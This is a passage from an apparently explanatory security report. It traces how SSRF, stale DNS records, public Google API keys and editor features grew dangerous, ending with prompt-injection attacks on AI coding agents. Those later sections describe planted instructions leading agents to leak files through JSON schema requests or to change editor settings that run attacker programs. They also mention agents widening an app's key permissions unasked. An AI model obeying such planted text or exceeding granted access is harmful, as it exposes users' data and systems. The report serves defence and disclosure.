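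The NVD gives the flaw a base score of 6.5, or medium, counting only a limited loss of confidentiality and integrity. That score is fair if the flaw lets a stranger look around an internal network, but too low if the server exposes credentials with wide permissions, and too high if nothing else can be reached from it. Unit 42 found that the leaked data ranged from network settings to source code and credentials, but it did not count the servers that leaked credentials, so its scan does not show how many of the 1,779 servers deserved a higher score.

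The results for each provider varied far more than one score could express:

| Cloud provider | Vulnerable Jira servers that leaked metadata |
|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 93% |
| Google Cloud | 80% |
| Alibaba | 71% |
| AWS | 68% |
| Hetzner | 21% |
| Microsoft Azure | 0% |

Unit 42 attributes Azure's zero to its header requirement, which suggests that the change Peterson and Netflix wanted would have worked against this flaw. Google also required a header, but only in the current version of its metadata service. Older versions answered requests without one unless the customer had disabled those versions. The senators therefore overstated Google's protections when they said Google had included mandatory ones since 2013. AWS made a similar mistake when it left its own old version running.

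Unit 42 also traced the faulty code back to March 2011, although the NVD listed only versions of Jira from November 2017 onwards. For more than a year, the flaw could not expose role credentials through AWS's metadata service, because Amazon did not introduce roles until June 2012. When Amazon added them, the flaw became much more dangerous on AWS without any change to Jira.

### SSRF in servers that supply tools to agents

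SSRF has since turned up in software built for AI agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers an agent tools, one of which may simply fetch any web address it receives. If nobody limits the addresses it accepts, that tool has the same weakness as a link preview.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. The tests flagged SSRF on 29, or 7%. Of the 414 servers, 380 did not use OAuth, the login system that the protocol makes optional, although some of these had other access controls.

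One server processed documents and had a tool that would fetch any address. When Padilla gave it the address of the AWS metadata service, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. He concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and so expose cloud credentials. The delay is only weak evidence, since a failed connection can also take a long time. He deliberately retrieved no metadata, and a machine that enforced version 2 of the service would have refused a simple fetch. The fix limited the tool to a list of approved sites.

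The count of 29 is also uncertain, because it comes from automated tests whose error rate Padilla had not yet measured and because he worked alone. He manually confirmed 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds. The 7% is not comparable with OWASP's 2.72%, because the two figures come from different tests on different kinds of software.

The scan may understate the problem in another respect. Padilla considered only attackers who contact an MCP server directly, and excluded prompt injection through documents that an agent reads. He also could not test servers that run on a user's own computer, which may be most MCP servers. A stranger cannot contact those servers from the internet, but could still write a web page or email that leads an agent to misuse the servers' tools.

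## Forgotten domain records after the move to cloud hosting

SSRF was an old flaw that became more dangerous when Amazon put credentials within its reach. Forgotten domain records also became more dangerous as companies moved to the cloud. The machines and addresses they pointed to used to stay with one owner for years, but with cloud hosting anyone could rent them.

### What a stale record is

A domain record is an entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the machine behind a name. The owner of example.com can add a record that points the subdomain shop.example.com to the numeric address of the machine that runs the shop, or to another name, such as one that a hosting company provides. If the shop closes and the owner gives up the machine but forgets to delete the record, the record is stale, or "dangling", and the name still leads to a machine that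 the owner no longer controls.

According to *All Your DNS Records Point to Us*, a 2016 study by Liu, Hao and Wang, the conventional wisdom was that stale records were "by and large safe". The study describes two older kinds of hosting in which this was generally true, because a stranger had no easy way to get the address a record pointed to. Universities and other large organisations ran their own machines on blocks of addresses they owned, so they kept an address even after they stopped using it. Smaller organisations rented space on a hosting company's server, where many websites shared one address that belonged to the host.

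### How cloud hosting let strangers claim old resources

Cloud providers keep their public addresses in a shared pool. When one customer gives up an address, the provider can assign it to another. If the first customer hasn't deleted the domain record for that address, the record then points to the second customer's machine. Providers assign addresses more or less at random, so a stranger can't request a particular one but can keep requesting new ones until one turns up that some company's record still points to.

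Cloud resources with names are easier to claim. Many cloud services let customers choose a name for a website or storage folder, then point their own subdomain to that name. Once the customer deletes the website, anyone may be able to register the name, and a stranger can find it in the old domain record. Liu and colleagues found a related weakness in outside services for online shops, blogs and similar sites, most of which let customers attach a domain to their account without proving that they owned it.

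Whoever holds the resource decides what visitors to the subdomain see, and can put a fake login page at a genuine company address. Some companies share login cookies (the small files that keep a visitor signed in) across all their subdomains, and the new holder may be able to collect them. A stale email record can let a stranger receive the company's messages.

Another new service made such pages more convincing. Browsers treat a website's connection as secure only if it has a certificate, and certificate authorities usually checked ownership by emailing an address whose mail a stranger could not read. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated authority that was new in 2016, accepted control of the web server as proof. Liu and colleagues used it to get a valid certificate for an abandoned subdomain of Travelocity, an online travel agency. People who had judged stale records harmless had tacitly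 assumed that strangers could get neither the address a record pointed to nor a certificate, and within a few years both assumptions had failed.

### The 2016 study as an early warning

Practitioners noticed the problem first. Liu and colleagues cite two blog posts, the first from October 2014 about abandoned outside services. The second, published in October 2015 by the security company Bishop Fox (2015), explained that Amazon gives a deleted machine's address to other customers and that organisations keep trusting that address.

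Liu and colleagues then measured how common stale records were. They collected the main domains that appeared over seven years in lists of the million most popular websites, and found about 570,000 subdomains of 10,000 popular sites, 2,700 educational domains and 1,700 government ones. For cloud addresses, they counted a stale record as confirmed only if their own software happened to obtain the address from Amazon or Microsoft. If nothing answered at an address in two scans a month apart, they counted the record as potentially exploitable.

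The researchers confirmed 791 exploitable records of all kinds and found another 5,982 potential ones. The confirmed records affected 277 of the 10,000 popular sites, 52 educational domains and 6 government domains. More than 90% of the exploitable records had been open to takeover for over a year. Collecting addresses cost about seven cents a day on Amazon. About half of the owners replied when notified, and only two thirds of those who acknowledged a problem with a subdomain fixed it.

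This was a better forecast than most of the early warnings about SSRF. The paper identified the change that had made stale records dangerous, counted the exposed records, and predicted that the problem would worsen as cloud use grew. It showed that attackers could exploit these records, but not whether any already had.

Later researchers found many more stale records, partly because they searched more widely. In 2018 Borgolte and colleagues counted over 700,000 domains pointing to cloud addresses that appeared to be free. Such counts depend heavily on how researchers decide that an address is free. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual tests on a set of cloud websites. A ping, which only checks whether a machine responds, got replies from 72% of them, while a request for a web page got replies from 89%. A researcher who relied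 on pings would have counted many working sites as abandoned.

### What attackers did with stale records

Frieß and colleagues provided the first research evidence of real attacks. In January 2020 they began monitoring 1.5 million domain names that large organisations had pointed to cloud services, and the list grew to 3.1 million over three years. After a few months they noticed that some inactive subdomains were active again and showed nearly identical maintenance notices in different languages. Thousands of other pages were hidden behind the notices.

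Finding more cases was hard because companies often change their own websites. Every week, the researchers saved each site's front page and list of pages, and looked for the same change appearing on unrelated sites at about the same time. They inspected these groups by hand and turned the shared features into signatures, such as the misspelling "Comming soon". They discarded any signature that also matched sites they knew to be clean, and checked that the matching sites had different owners, since a company that manages many unused domains might legitimately change them all at once.

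They found 20,904 hijacks. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500. Many hijacks ended within 15 days, but more than a third lasted longer than 65 days. The number of subdomains that attackers controlled at any one time rose from late 2021 through 2023.

Most of the attackers wanted search traffic. About 75% of the pages collected were spam meant to push other sites up the search rankings, which works because search engines tend to treat old company domains and their subdomains as reputable. The attackers uploaded an average of 31,810 pages per site, mainly to advertise gambling, and aimed much of the advertising at Indonesia, where gambling is illegal. Gambling sites paid them for the visitors they sent. The researchers found almost no malware, but they did find 83 stolen login cookies for sale, linked to three of the hijacked subdomains.

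In every hijack, the attacker had registered a name that a customer had once chosen; none involved a recycled numeric address. Frieß and colleagues present this as a surprise because earlier work had concentrated on addresses, but Liu and colleagues had also covered reusable names. One of the services Liu and colleagues tested in 2016 was an older Microsoft naming scheme for cloud machines, and Frieß and colleagues later found 1,037 abuses of it. Liu and colleagues were less accurate about motives. They discussed phishing, stolen cookies and email fraud at length, but did not foresee that the main use would be gambling spam.

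The 2024 results may understate quieter attacks because the method depends on finding the same content on many sites. It catches mass spam well but is poor at catching a single careful phishing page aimed at one company's staff. Some attackers do more harm. Hazy Hawk, a group tracked by the security company Infoblox, took over subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of several companies to spread scams and malware, according to 三村 (2026) in *Hazy Hawk、放置されたDNS CNAMEから正規サブドメインを乗っ取り CDCや企業ドメインを詐欺・マルウェア配布に悪用*.

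The start of the abuse is uncertain. Frieß and colleagues found an unusual burst of certificates in the summer of 2017, about a year after Liu and colleagues published, for subdomains that attackers later used. They took this as a sign that someone was already collecting vulnerable names. The certificates are only indirect evidence, and they cannot show whether the attackers learned of the opportunity from the research or found it themselves.

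### Two tests in 2026

*Welcome to Danglegeddon*, published by the security company Silent Push in July 2026, describes a test that used AI to speed up the search for forgotten domain records. The company's researchers began with 12,500 domains of governments, banks, carmakers and drug companies, all of which allowed this kind of testing. They found about 16,000 stale subdomains and automated the takeover of 4,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 helped match records with vulnerable services and write the necessary scripts, which were ready within hours.

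The technique was years old, and AI mainly reduced the labour of applying it to thousands of organisations. Attackers have usually used stale records to make money, as SecurityWeek noted, so less valuable targets become worth pursuing when searching takes less work. Silent Push did not run the same search without AI, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. It describes only four takeovers in any detail, so the figure of 4,000 is better read as a count of what its software could claim than of takeovers it demonstrated.

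Silent Push also estimated that a coordinated attack could cost the drug industry alone hundreds of billions of dollars, which is much less convincing. The estimate relies on how many drug companies use Microsoft's cloud and on the cost of unrelated attacks such as NotPetya, malware that spread through corporate networks in 2017. The company sells a service for finding stale records, and it concedes that taking over a subdomain "isn't itself an intrusion". An attacker would need other mistakes to get any further, such as weak login checks or excessive trust between systems.

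The other test, published on 24 November, concerned the numeric addresses that criminals in the 2024 study had left alone. Intruder's *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* describes how the British security company drew 450,000 addresses from Amazon's pool in 48 hours. Live records still pointed to 28 of them, including records for five subdomains of the US Treasury. In 2016, Liu and colleagues had collected about 5,000 new addresses a day from the main part of Amazon's pool, so any controls Amazon had added since then did not stop Intruder from working far faster.

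The price in the title is the average cost per match, and Intruder could not choose which companies it matched. Taking over a specific subdomain would be much harder, since Amazon would have to reissue that exact address to the attacker. Intruder put up its own test pages and did not obtain certificates, passwords or cookies, according to YAC News' *Five U.S. Treasury subdomains taken over via stale DNS records* (2026). It had no access to the Treasury's internal networks and presented no evidence that anyone else had used the records. By 28 November, the five subdomains no longer led anywhere.

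Almost half of the 28 takeovers involved government bodies. In 2016 Liu and colleagues found few exploitable government records, which they explained by noting that most government domains did not use Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The difference fits the idea that organisations became vulnerable as they moved to the cloud, but the samples are not comparable, because Intruder chose its targets from organisations that invite security reports, and governments may be unusually common among them.

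### What providers changed and what they left to customers

Providers can prevent most takeovers of named resources. Google Cloud gives each resource a random name, so a stranger cannot choose to register an old name again, and Frieß and colleagues found no hijacks there. They recommended that other providers also assign random names or stop releasing old names for reuse.

A provider can also ask customers to prove that they own a domain before attaching it to a resource, usually by adding a code to the domain's records. A stranger who has claimed an abandoned website cannot add that code. Liu and colleagues had thought ownership checks would be too burdensome for Microsoft because it would have to store every name each customer had used, but a code in the customer's own records makes that unnecessary. Microsoft's Azure now supports such codes. In the Silent Push test, provider safeguards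 protected about 5,000 of the stale subdomains, but Silent Push still found abandoned Azure resources the easiest to take over, so the checks evidently do not cover all of them.

Amazon has mostly tried to catch people who abuse its address pool. Assetnote's *Eliminating Dangling Elastic IP Takeovers with Ghostbuster* (2022) reported that Amazon banned accounts it caught taking over addresses, and argued that bans were not a viable solution. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (Pauley, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) described further measures that Amazon planned in response to that paper's research. Amazon blocked Intruder's account in 2026, but only after Intruder had found its 28 matches.

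Intruder asked Amazon to limit how many addresses a customer could take each month and to apply any block to all of that customer's accounts. On 17 November Amazon replied that it planned no changes, because it considered the takeovers a result of customers' DNS records and not a flaw in its services. Amazon also blamed its customer after the Capital One breach, but the argument is stronger here, because the customer wrote the record and only the customer can delete it. However, Amazon alone decides how quickly it reissues an address and how many addresses a stranger can try.

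Views on how serious stale records are have therefore changed unevenly. CVEs are a poor fit for them because the mistake is in one company's settings. Many companies that own such records now accept reports of them through bug bounties, which is how Intruder reported its findings, but Amazon still treats the same takeovers as someone else's mistake.

Silent Push advises customers to delete the record before they give up the resource, which avoids the problem. It also recommends adding a type of DNS record that restricts which authorities may issue certificates for a domain. Frieß and colleagues think this restriction is unlikely to work, since an attacker can usually open an account with one of the permitted authorities. They prefer monitoring the public logs of new certificates, which can alert a company within hours if someone gets a certificate for a subdomain it has forgotten. There is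 no alert if the attacker doesn't get a certificate, and only 18.2% of the hijacked names in their study had a valid one.

Deleting a record is easy once someone knows that it exists. Penn State reported that researchers from the 2022 study interviewed affected organisations and found that many could not see how their departments were using, or closing, dozens or hundreds of cloud accounts. Takahashi (2026) reports in *ドメイン名は“存命中”でも乗っ取られる* that when staff at the Japanese telecoms company NTT Docomo Business were asked about old records, they said they had been too busy and forgot, had left it to a contractor, or no longer remembered what that kind of record was. The company's security team found that the best way to persuade a department to act was to take over its subdomain first and then offer to help fix it.

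## Google API keys that became credentials when Gemini arrived

Google's API keys became dangerous when Google added a new service, its Gemini AI models, that accepted keys customers had already published on their websites. The keys and accounts still belonged to the same customers, whereas a forgotten domain record becomes dangerous when a stranger acquires the machine or name it points to.

### What the keys were for

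An API is an interface through which one program requests a service from another. A website that displays a Google map requests it through the Maps API and sends an API key, a string of letters and numbers, with the request. The key tells Google which customer's project the request belongs to, so that Google can bill the right account and apply the right usage limits. (A project is the unit in which customers group the Google services they use.)

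A visitor's browser needs the key to load the map, so anyone can find it in the page's source code. Google expected this. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, which Leon wrote for the security company Truffle Security in February 2026, points out that Google's instructions for Maps tell developers to paste the key directly into the page. Google also tells developers who use Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, that "API keys for Firebase services are not secret" and that they can "just embed them in code". Its reason is that these keys only identify a project, while separate rules decide who may read its data.

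That advice holds only if the key is restricted to Firebase services, as Firebase now states. Developers can give any key a list of the APIs it may use. Firebase explains that a key without a list works for every API enabled in the project. Leon found that new keys created in Google Cloud had no list by default.

Published keys always carried some risk. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) notes that a stranger can copy a Maps key and use it at the owner's expense. Owners can restrict a key to their own website, but a script can fake the part of the request that names the site. Still, the likely harm was a larger Maps bill, and no private data depended on keeping the key secret.

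### How an old key gained access to Gemini

In Leon's example, a developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it as Google instructed. Three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to build an internal prototype. If the key is unrestricted, it now also works for Gemini. Google did not warn the developer, ask anyone to confirm the change or send an email.

Anyone who copies the key from the website can then read documents the company has uploaded to Gemini. They can also send Gemini requests at the company's expense, which Leon estimated could cost thousands of dollars a day, or use up the company's quota so that its Gemini services stop working.

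Google gave Gemini developers the opposite advice. *Get a Gemini API key*, written when Gemini 1.5 was current, told them to keep their keys secure because Gemini used keys for authorization, which means checking who is allowed in. Google was therefore telling different groups of developers to treat keys as public or as secret, although a single key could serve both purposes. Anyone who compared the two sets of instructions could have noticed the conflict before Truffle Security reported it.

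### Why Truffle Security called it privilege escalation

Leon argued that this was privilege escalation, in which someone gains permissions they were not supposed to have, rather than misconfiguration, in which a customer sets something up incorrectly. The customer published the key when it was safe to do so, and Google later let the key's permissions grow without telling the customer. He blamed the unrestricted default and Google's use of one kind of key both to identify projects and to protect private data.

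It is hard to argue that customers should have known better, since Google's own engineers had published keys that later worked for Gemini. A developer who followed Google's Maps instructions and accepted the default settings could end up exposed without doing anything further. There is still a case for blaming the customer, because a key restricted to Maps would never have worked for Gemini, and Google displayed a warning about "unauthorized use" when people created unrestricted keys. Amazon had blamed its customer in a similar way after the Capital One breach, but Capital One's firewall was misconfigured from the start.

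### The scan and its limits

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and nothing on the page used AI.

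The company tested the keys by asking Gemini for a list of available models (Willison, 2026). A successful test proves that Gemini accepted the key, but not that the project had private files in Gemini or that anyone had abused the key.

The test also doesn't show when a key gained access to Gemini. Some developers create a key for Gemini and publish it by mistake, and that key would pass too. Leon used the Internet Archive to rule this out for one of Google's keys, but describes no such check for the others, so the 2,863 may include some ordinary leaks. He also doesn't say how many Google keys were in the archive he searched, so readers can't work out what share of published keys had the problem.

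The scan also missed keys inside mobile apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* describes a February 2026 search of 250,000 apps by the mobile security company Quokka. Quokka found Google keys in 39.5% of the apps and more than 35,000 different keys in all. Those figures don't show how many of the keys worked for Gemini.

Truffle Security sells tools that search for exposed secrets, and Leon recommends its scanner at the end of his article, so the company had a commercial reason to make the problem sound large. But Google asked for the full list of keys and began blocking them from Gemini, which is good evidence that the problem was real.

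### How Google's rating changed

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. On 25 November Google decided the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security objected and supplied examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised its severity. On 13 January 2026 Google classed the flaw as "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ" in Tier 1.

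Google's first answer was narrowly accurate, since an unrestricted key was supposed to work for every API in its project. That rule became unsafe once customers could enable Gemini in those projects. The danger already existed on 25 November, and Google changed the rating a week later only because it had seen new evidence. Leon credits the examples from Google's own websites. They probably persuaded the reviewers because they made it much harder to blame the problem on careless customers.

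The final label, "READ", also covers only part of the harm. It appears to refer to data exposure, while the losses users later described were bills.

The 90 days Truffle Security had given Google before publication ended on 19 February. Google had not finished the underlying fix, so Leon's article could help attackers as well as warn key owners.

### Losses that users described

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) includes three people's accounts of large bills. A developer in Truffle's Slack group said an attacker had run up $1 million in charges. The owner of a small Canadian business wrote to the company about a $10,000 bill, and a developer on Reddit described $82,000 in charges within 48 hours.

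These are the users' own accounts, and Truffle Security gives no billing records to support them. The Reddit user said someone had stolen a Gemini key, which could mean an old Maps key or one created for Gemini and then leaked, so the accounts are weak evidence of how much this flaw cost.

Bills of this size are plausible, though. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers the theft of paid AI access, however the thieves get the credentials. Marc David's *LLMjacking* (2026) gives that report's main figures: some victims had more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and some lost $1 million before the access was cut off. Criminals also resell stolen access. One service, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, offers unlimited AI use for about $60 a month. This market helps explain why a key copied from a web page might be worth stealing even if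 its owner has no private files in Gemini.

### What Google changed

Google first looked for leaked keys and blocked them from Gemini. From 7 May 2026 it also blocked unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time. The main change came on 19 June, when the Gemini API stopped accepting all unrestricted keys, according to a notice from Google.

Google is replacing its old "standard" keys for the Gemini API with authorization keys, according to *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, an article from the cloud consultancy DoiT. Each new key belongs to a service account, an identity for a program that can have its own permissions, and works only for Gemini by default. Firebase still tells developers that they can safely publish keys restricted to its own services. Google is therefore leaving the published keys in place but ending their access to Gemini. Amazon was more cautious with its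 metadata service, another source of credentials, and left the old version running beside the new one.

The June change left a gap, because Gemini still accepted standard keys whose list of allowed APIs included it. Google may have created some of those lists itself. In May 2024 Firebase limited the unrestricted keys it had automatically created for customers to Firebase's own APIs and any others already enabled in the project. This stopped the keys from gaining access to services enabled later, but if a project already used Gemini, the list for its public key would have included Gemini.

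Google planned to close the gap by rejecting all standard keys in September 2026, but only the June change is confirmed. Google's documentation describes the September cut-off only as a future change. Abbi Labs, whose guide draws on that documentation and was updated on 29 November, reports that Gemini rejects unrestricted keys but does not mention a full cut-off.

In *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users whose tools did not work with the new key format asked for the old one back. Google's staff told them to report incompatible tools and said AI Studio would now create only the new keys.

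Firebase has since tightened another route to Gemini, its AI Logic service, which lets apps call Gemini directly. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reported that Firebase would start rejecting calls from apps that could not prove they were genuine. Developers who need more time can delay this until 21 January 2027.

Deleting an exposed key does not stop a thief immediately. The security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes, compared with about five seconds for service account keys, according to PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows*. The delay mattered little when a key only identified a project, but now that the key is a Gemini credential, it gives a thief more time to read files and run up charges.

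### Permissions that widen after someone grants them

An unrestricted key could use any API enabled in its project. As Google added APIs, each new one could widen the permissions of keys created years earlier. The owner of a Maps key from early 2023 could not have excluded the Gemini API by name, because it did not exist yet. Hardy's programmers had the same difficulty with a directory that had not yet been named. But a list of allowed APIs would have protected the owner without foresight, because it would have blocked any API released later.

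The people involved were also unlikely to notice the danger. The developer who enabled Gemini might not have known about a key on the company's website, and the person who published the key might have left. Even after receiving Google's reminder, one person reported in *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong* that they had checked every project in the organisation and could not tell which key Google meant.

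Google was in a better position to notice. In its reminder, it told owners that their project had the Gemini API enabled and contained at least one unrestricted key, so it could evidently detect the combination. Google could have run the same check whenever a customer enabled Gemini, and either asked the customer which keys should have access or given access to none.

The rule for unrestricted keys was a warning sign, because it gave them access to services that did not yet exist. Nobody could have predicted from it which new service would cause harm, or when. Another mapping API would mostly have added to the possible bill, while Gemini also held private files and offered something criminals could resell. Truffle Security recognised the danger before the losses it later reported, but after Google had connected the keys to Gemini, so it detected the problem early rather than forecasting it.

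In this case Google added an AI service, not an agent. A thief sent requests to Gemini that the key's owner paid for, and no model had to use tools to act. A file storage service that accepted the same keys could have exposed private data in much the same way. However, coding agents may now be creating new cases. Abbi Labs describes agents that, when asked to add an AI feature to an app, reuse the app's public Firebase key and add Gemini to the key's allowed APIs, though it does not say how often this happens. An agent's own permissions could also widen, as those of Google's keys did. If a user lets an agent use every service connected to an account, the agent gains new powers each time the user connects another.

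## Code editor features that became unsafe when agents could use them

Like Google's API keys, code editors became more dangerous when their makers connected them to AI. The makers added agents, which could use features that previously needed a person at the keyboard.

Programmers usually write code in an integrated development environment (IDE), an editor that can also check, build and run that code. Microsoft's VS Code is one of the best known, and the AI editor Cursor is based on it. A VS Code team member quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) said that the editor and its extensions "can execute code based on files within the folder", because features such as autocomplete and compilation depend on doing so.

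### The old features and the trust question

Some settings tell the editor which program to run. For example, a settings file can hold the location of PHP on the user's machine, and the editor runs whatever program is there to check PHP code. Projects can also include files that change how the editor behaves, perhaps so that everyone on a team builds the code in the same way. A file in JSON, a common text format for data, can give the web address of a schema, which defines what the file should contain. The editor downloads the schema to suggest entries and point out mistakes.

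All of these could do harm. A settings file might name a malicious program, and the address of a schema might contain private data, which the editor would send out when it requested the schema. But users had little to fear while they made the changes themselves, because people who can edit the settings on their own computer can already run any program they like.

A project from a stranger might contain harmful files, so when users open a folder, VS Code asks whether they trust whoever wrote the code. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) argued that users know where their code came from, whether that is their company ("probably ok") or "some random person on the internet". If they trust the author, the editor and its extensions can run code, and VS Code won't ask again. If they don't, the folder opens in Restricted Mode, which turns off potentially harmful features.

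Asking programmers whether they trust a project made sense when only its authors and the user changed the files. An agent also changes files, and it may do so because of something it read on a web page. Even in a colleague's project that a programmer is right to trust, an agent may follow a stranger's instructions.

### What Marzouk found

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for flaws in editors with AI agents and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVEs, in products including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Marzouk was most surprised that several general attack methods worked on every AI editor tested.

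Each attack needed three conditions. The agent had to follow instructions planted in something it read (prompt injection). It had to be able to act without asking the user, typically by writing a file. The editor had to have an ordinary feature that would do something harmful with what the agent had written.

Attackers could plant the text in a project's documentation, a web page the user had pasted a link to, or a file's name. Some of it used characters that a model can read but a person can't see. In one group of attacks, the agent read a private file and wrote a JSON document that referred to a schema on the attacker's site, so that the editor's request for the schema sent the data to the attacker. In others, the agent changed a setting so that the editor ran the attacker's program. The user did not have to click anything or reopen the project.

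Earlier attacks on coding agents had mostly exploited a flawed tool or changed the agent's own configuration. Marzouk's attacks used parts of the editor that had nothing to do with AI. Marzouk said of the companies, "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years." A test of the agent alone or a review of the editor alone could have missed these attacks, because the danger came from the two together.

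These findings came from products that people were already using, so they are not forecasts. The Hacker News describes what attackers could do and mentions no victims. Some of the findings were already public, including Cursor's schema flaw, which had been public since June 2025.

### How companies rated the same behaviour

The companies disagreed about whether these were vulnerabilities. The table shows how they responded to three of the attacks, according to The Hacker News. A dash means the article lists no such attack on that product.

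| Product | Data leak through a schema | Change to editor settings | Change to a project file that overrides settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Roo Code | CVE | CVE | CVE |
| GitHub Copilot | No CVE | CVE | CVE |
| JetBrains Junie | CVE | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE | – |
| Kiro | No CVE | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

Copilot has CVEs for two of the attacks but none for the leak, which may be because running an attacker's program is worse than leaking a file. But severity can't explain why the leak has a CVE in Cursor. Companies can also respond to a problem that has no CVE. For example, VS Code, where many people use Copilot, now has a list of trusted sites for schemas.

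INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an entry in a database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw in Cursor a score of 5.9, or medium. Cursor fixed it by turning schema downloads off, so users lost the suggestions and explanations that schemas provide. In *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user called the choice between those features and safety "a terrible dillemma" and asked for VS Code's list of trusted domains, which limits downloads without turning them off. A reply in another thread, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, confirmed that Cursor didn't have this list.

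Amazon seems to have changed its mind about a similar attack on Kiro, its AI editor. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October bulletin, describes an attack in which planted instructions led the agent to change settings files and so run a program. Amazon said the attack required "local system access", and the bulletin lists no CVE. Amazon had added an approval step in August, but only in Kiro's more cautious Supervised mode. Eight months after the bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) described Kiro's agent writing to a file whose commands the editor runs when someone opens the folder. Amazon assigned this attack a CVE and wrote that "remote unauthenticated actors" might be able to carry it out. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists high scores of 8.8 and 8.6 under two versions of CVSS.

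In both flaws, an agent wrote to a file and the editor ran a program as a result, but the files were different, so the two ratings aren't quite of the same flaw. The bulletins differ most in whom Amazon counted as a possible attacker. The 2026 description better fits someone who plants text on a web page, since that person needs no access to the victim's computer.

Another dispute that June was about consent. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that works inside several editors, would start MCP servers named in a project's configuration. Starting one of these tool servers means running a command, so a malicious project could run commands without misleading a model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) stresses that the user must first agree to trust the project. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Wiz pointed out that Amazon Q did not ask the user about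 the servers themselves. Amazon then added a prompt that does. It also limited which of the machine's stored values the servers could read, as The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports.

Amazon fixed this behaviour as a vulnerability, but Microsoft still allows much the same behaviour and documents it as normal. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells users that once they trust a project, its MCP servers can start without another prompt, and advises them to check the configuration first.

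When programmers complained about malicious projects that ran tasks automatically, the VS Code team member defended the trust prompt by replying that anyone who trusted such a project would be vulnerable even with automatic tasks off. He was right about code that the project's authors wrote. The prompt is less effective against planted instructions, because they can sit in text that nobody would think of as code. The current edition of Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* acknowledges that any file an agent reads could in theory contain them. It advises people to stay in Restricted Mode, which disables agents, until they have reviewed the project for malicious content, whereas in 2021 they only had to know who wrote it.

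### "Secure for AI"

Marzouk proposes a principle called "Secure for AI". Companies already try to make products secure by design, by considering attacks from the start, and secure by default, by shipping them with safe settings. Marzouk wants them also to consider how someone could misuse a product's AI parts over time. For an editor, this means reviewing its old features again when adding an agent. Marzouk also recommends giving agents' tools as few permissions as possible and running commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks they can reach.

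The principle is a good guide to when a company should review its editor's features again, but it is less helpful for choosing which ones to review, since a mature editor has many features and most will stay harmless. The three conditions narrow the search somewhat, because a feature matters only if it acts on something the agent can change.

Such a review might produce something like the list of "protected paths" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists files and folders that a user's general permission to edit a project doesn't let the agent change. They include the settings folders of VS Code and JetBrains editors, startup scripts, and the configuration of many build tools. Nearly everything on the list is older than coding agents and was once an ordinary file to edit. The list's weakness is that it protects only the files someone thought to include.

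### Auto-approval

Auto-approval, which lets an agent write a file without asking, was the easiest of the three conditions to change because it is a setting. Developers probably can't eliminate prompt injection, as David C argued, and programmers want to keep the editor features. According to The Hacker News, the editors auto-approved writes to files inside the open project by default, and the attacks on settings and project files depended on this.

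Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode, where an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts, edits inside the project folder could skip the review because programmers can inspect them later through version control, which records every change to the code. Later inspection is a reasonable safeguard for source code, which does nothing until someone runs it, but it comes too late if the editor acts on a changed setting immediately.

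People also grant agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with no approvals at all in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

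Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still supervising. They may be supervising for ordinary mistakes, but the interruptions are little evidence that they would stop an attack. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have no time to interrupt an attack that succeeds as soon as the agent writes a file. The data come from only one company's product.

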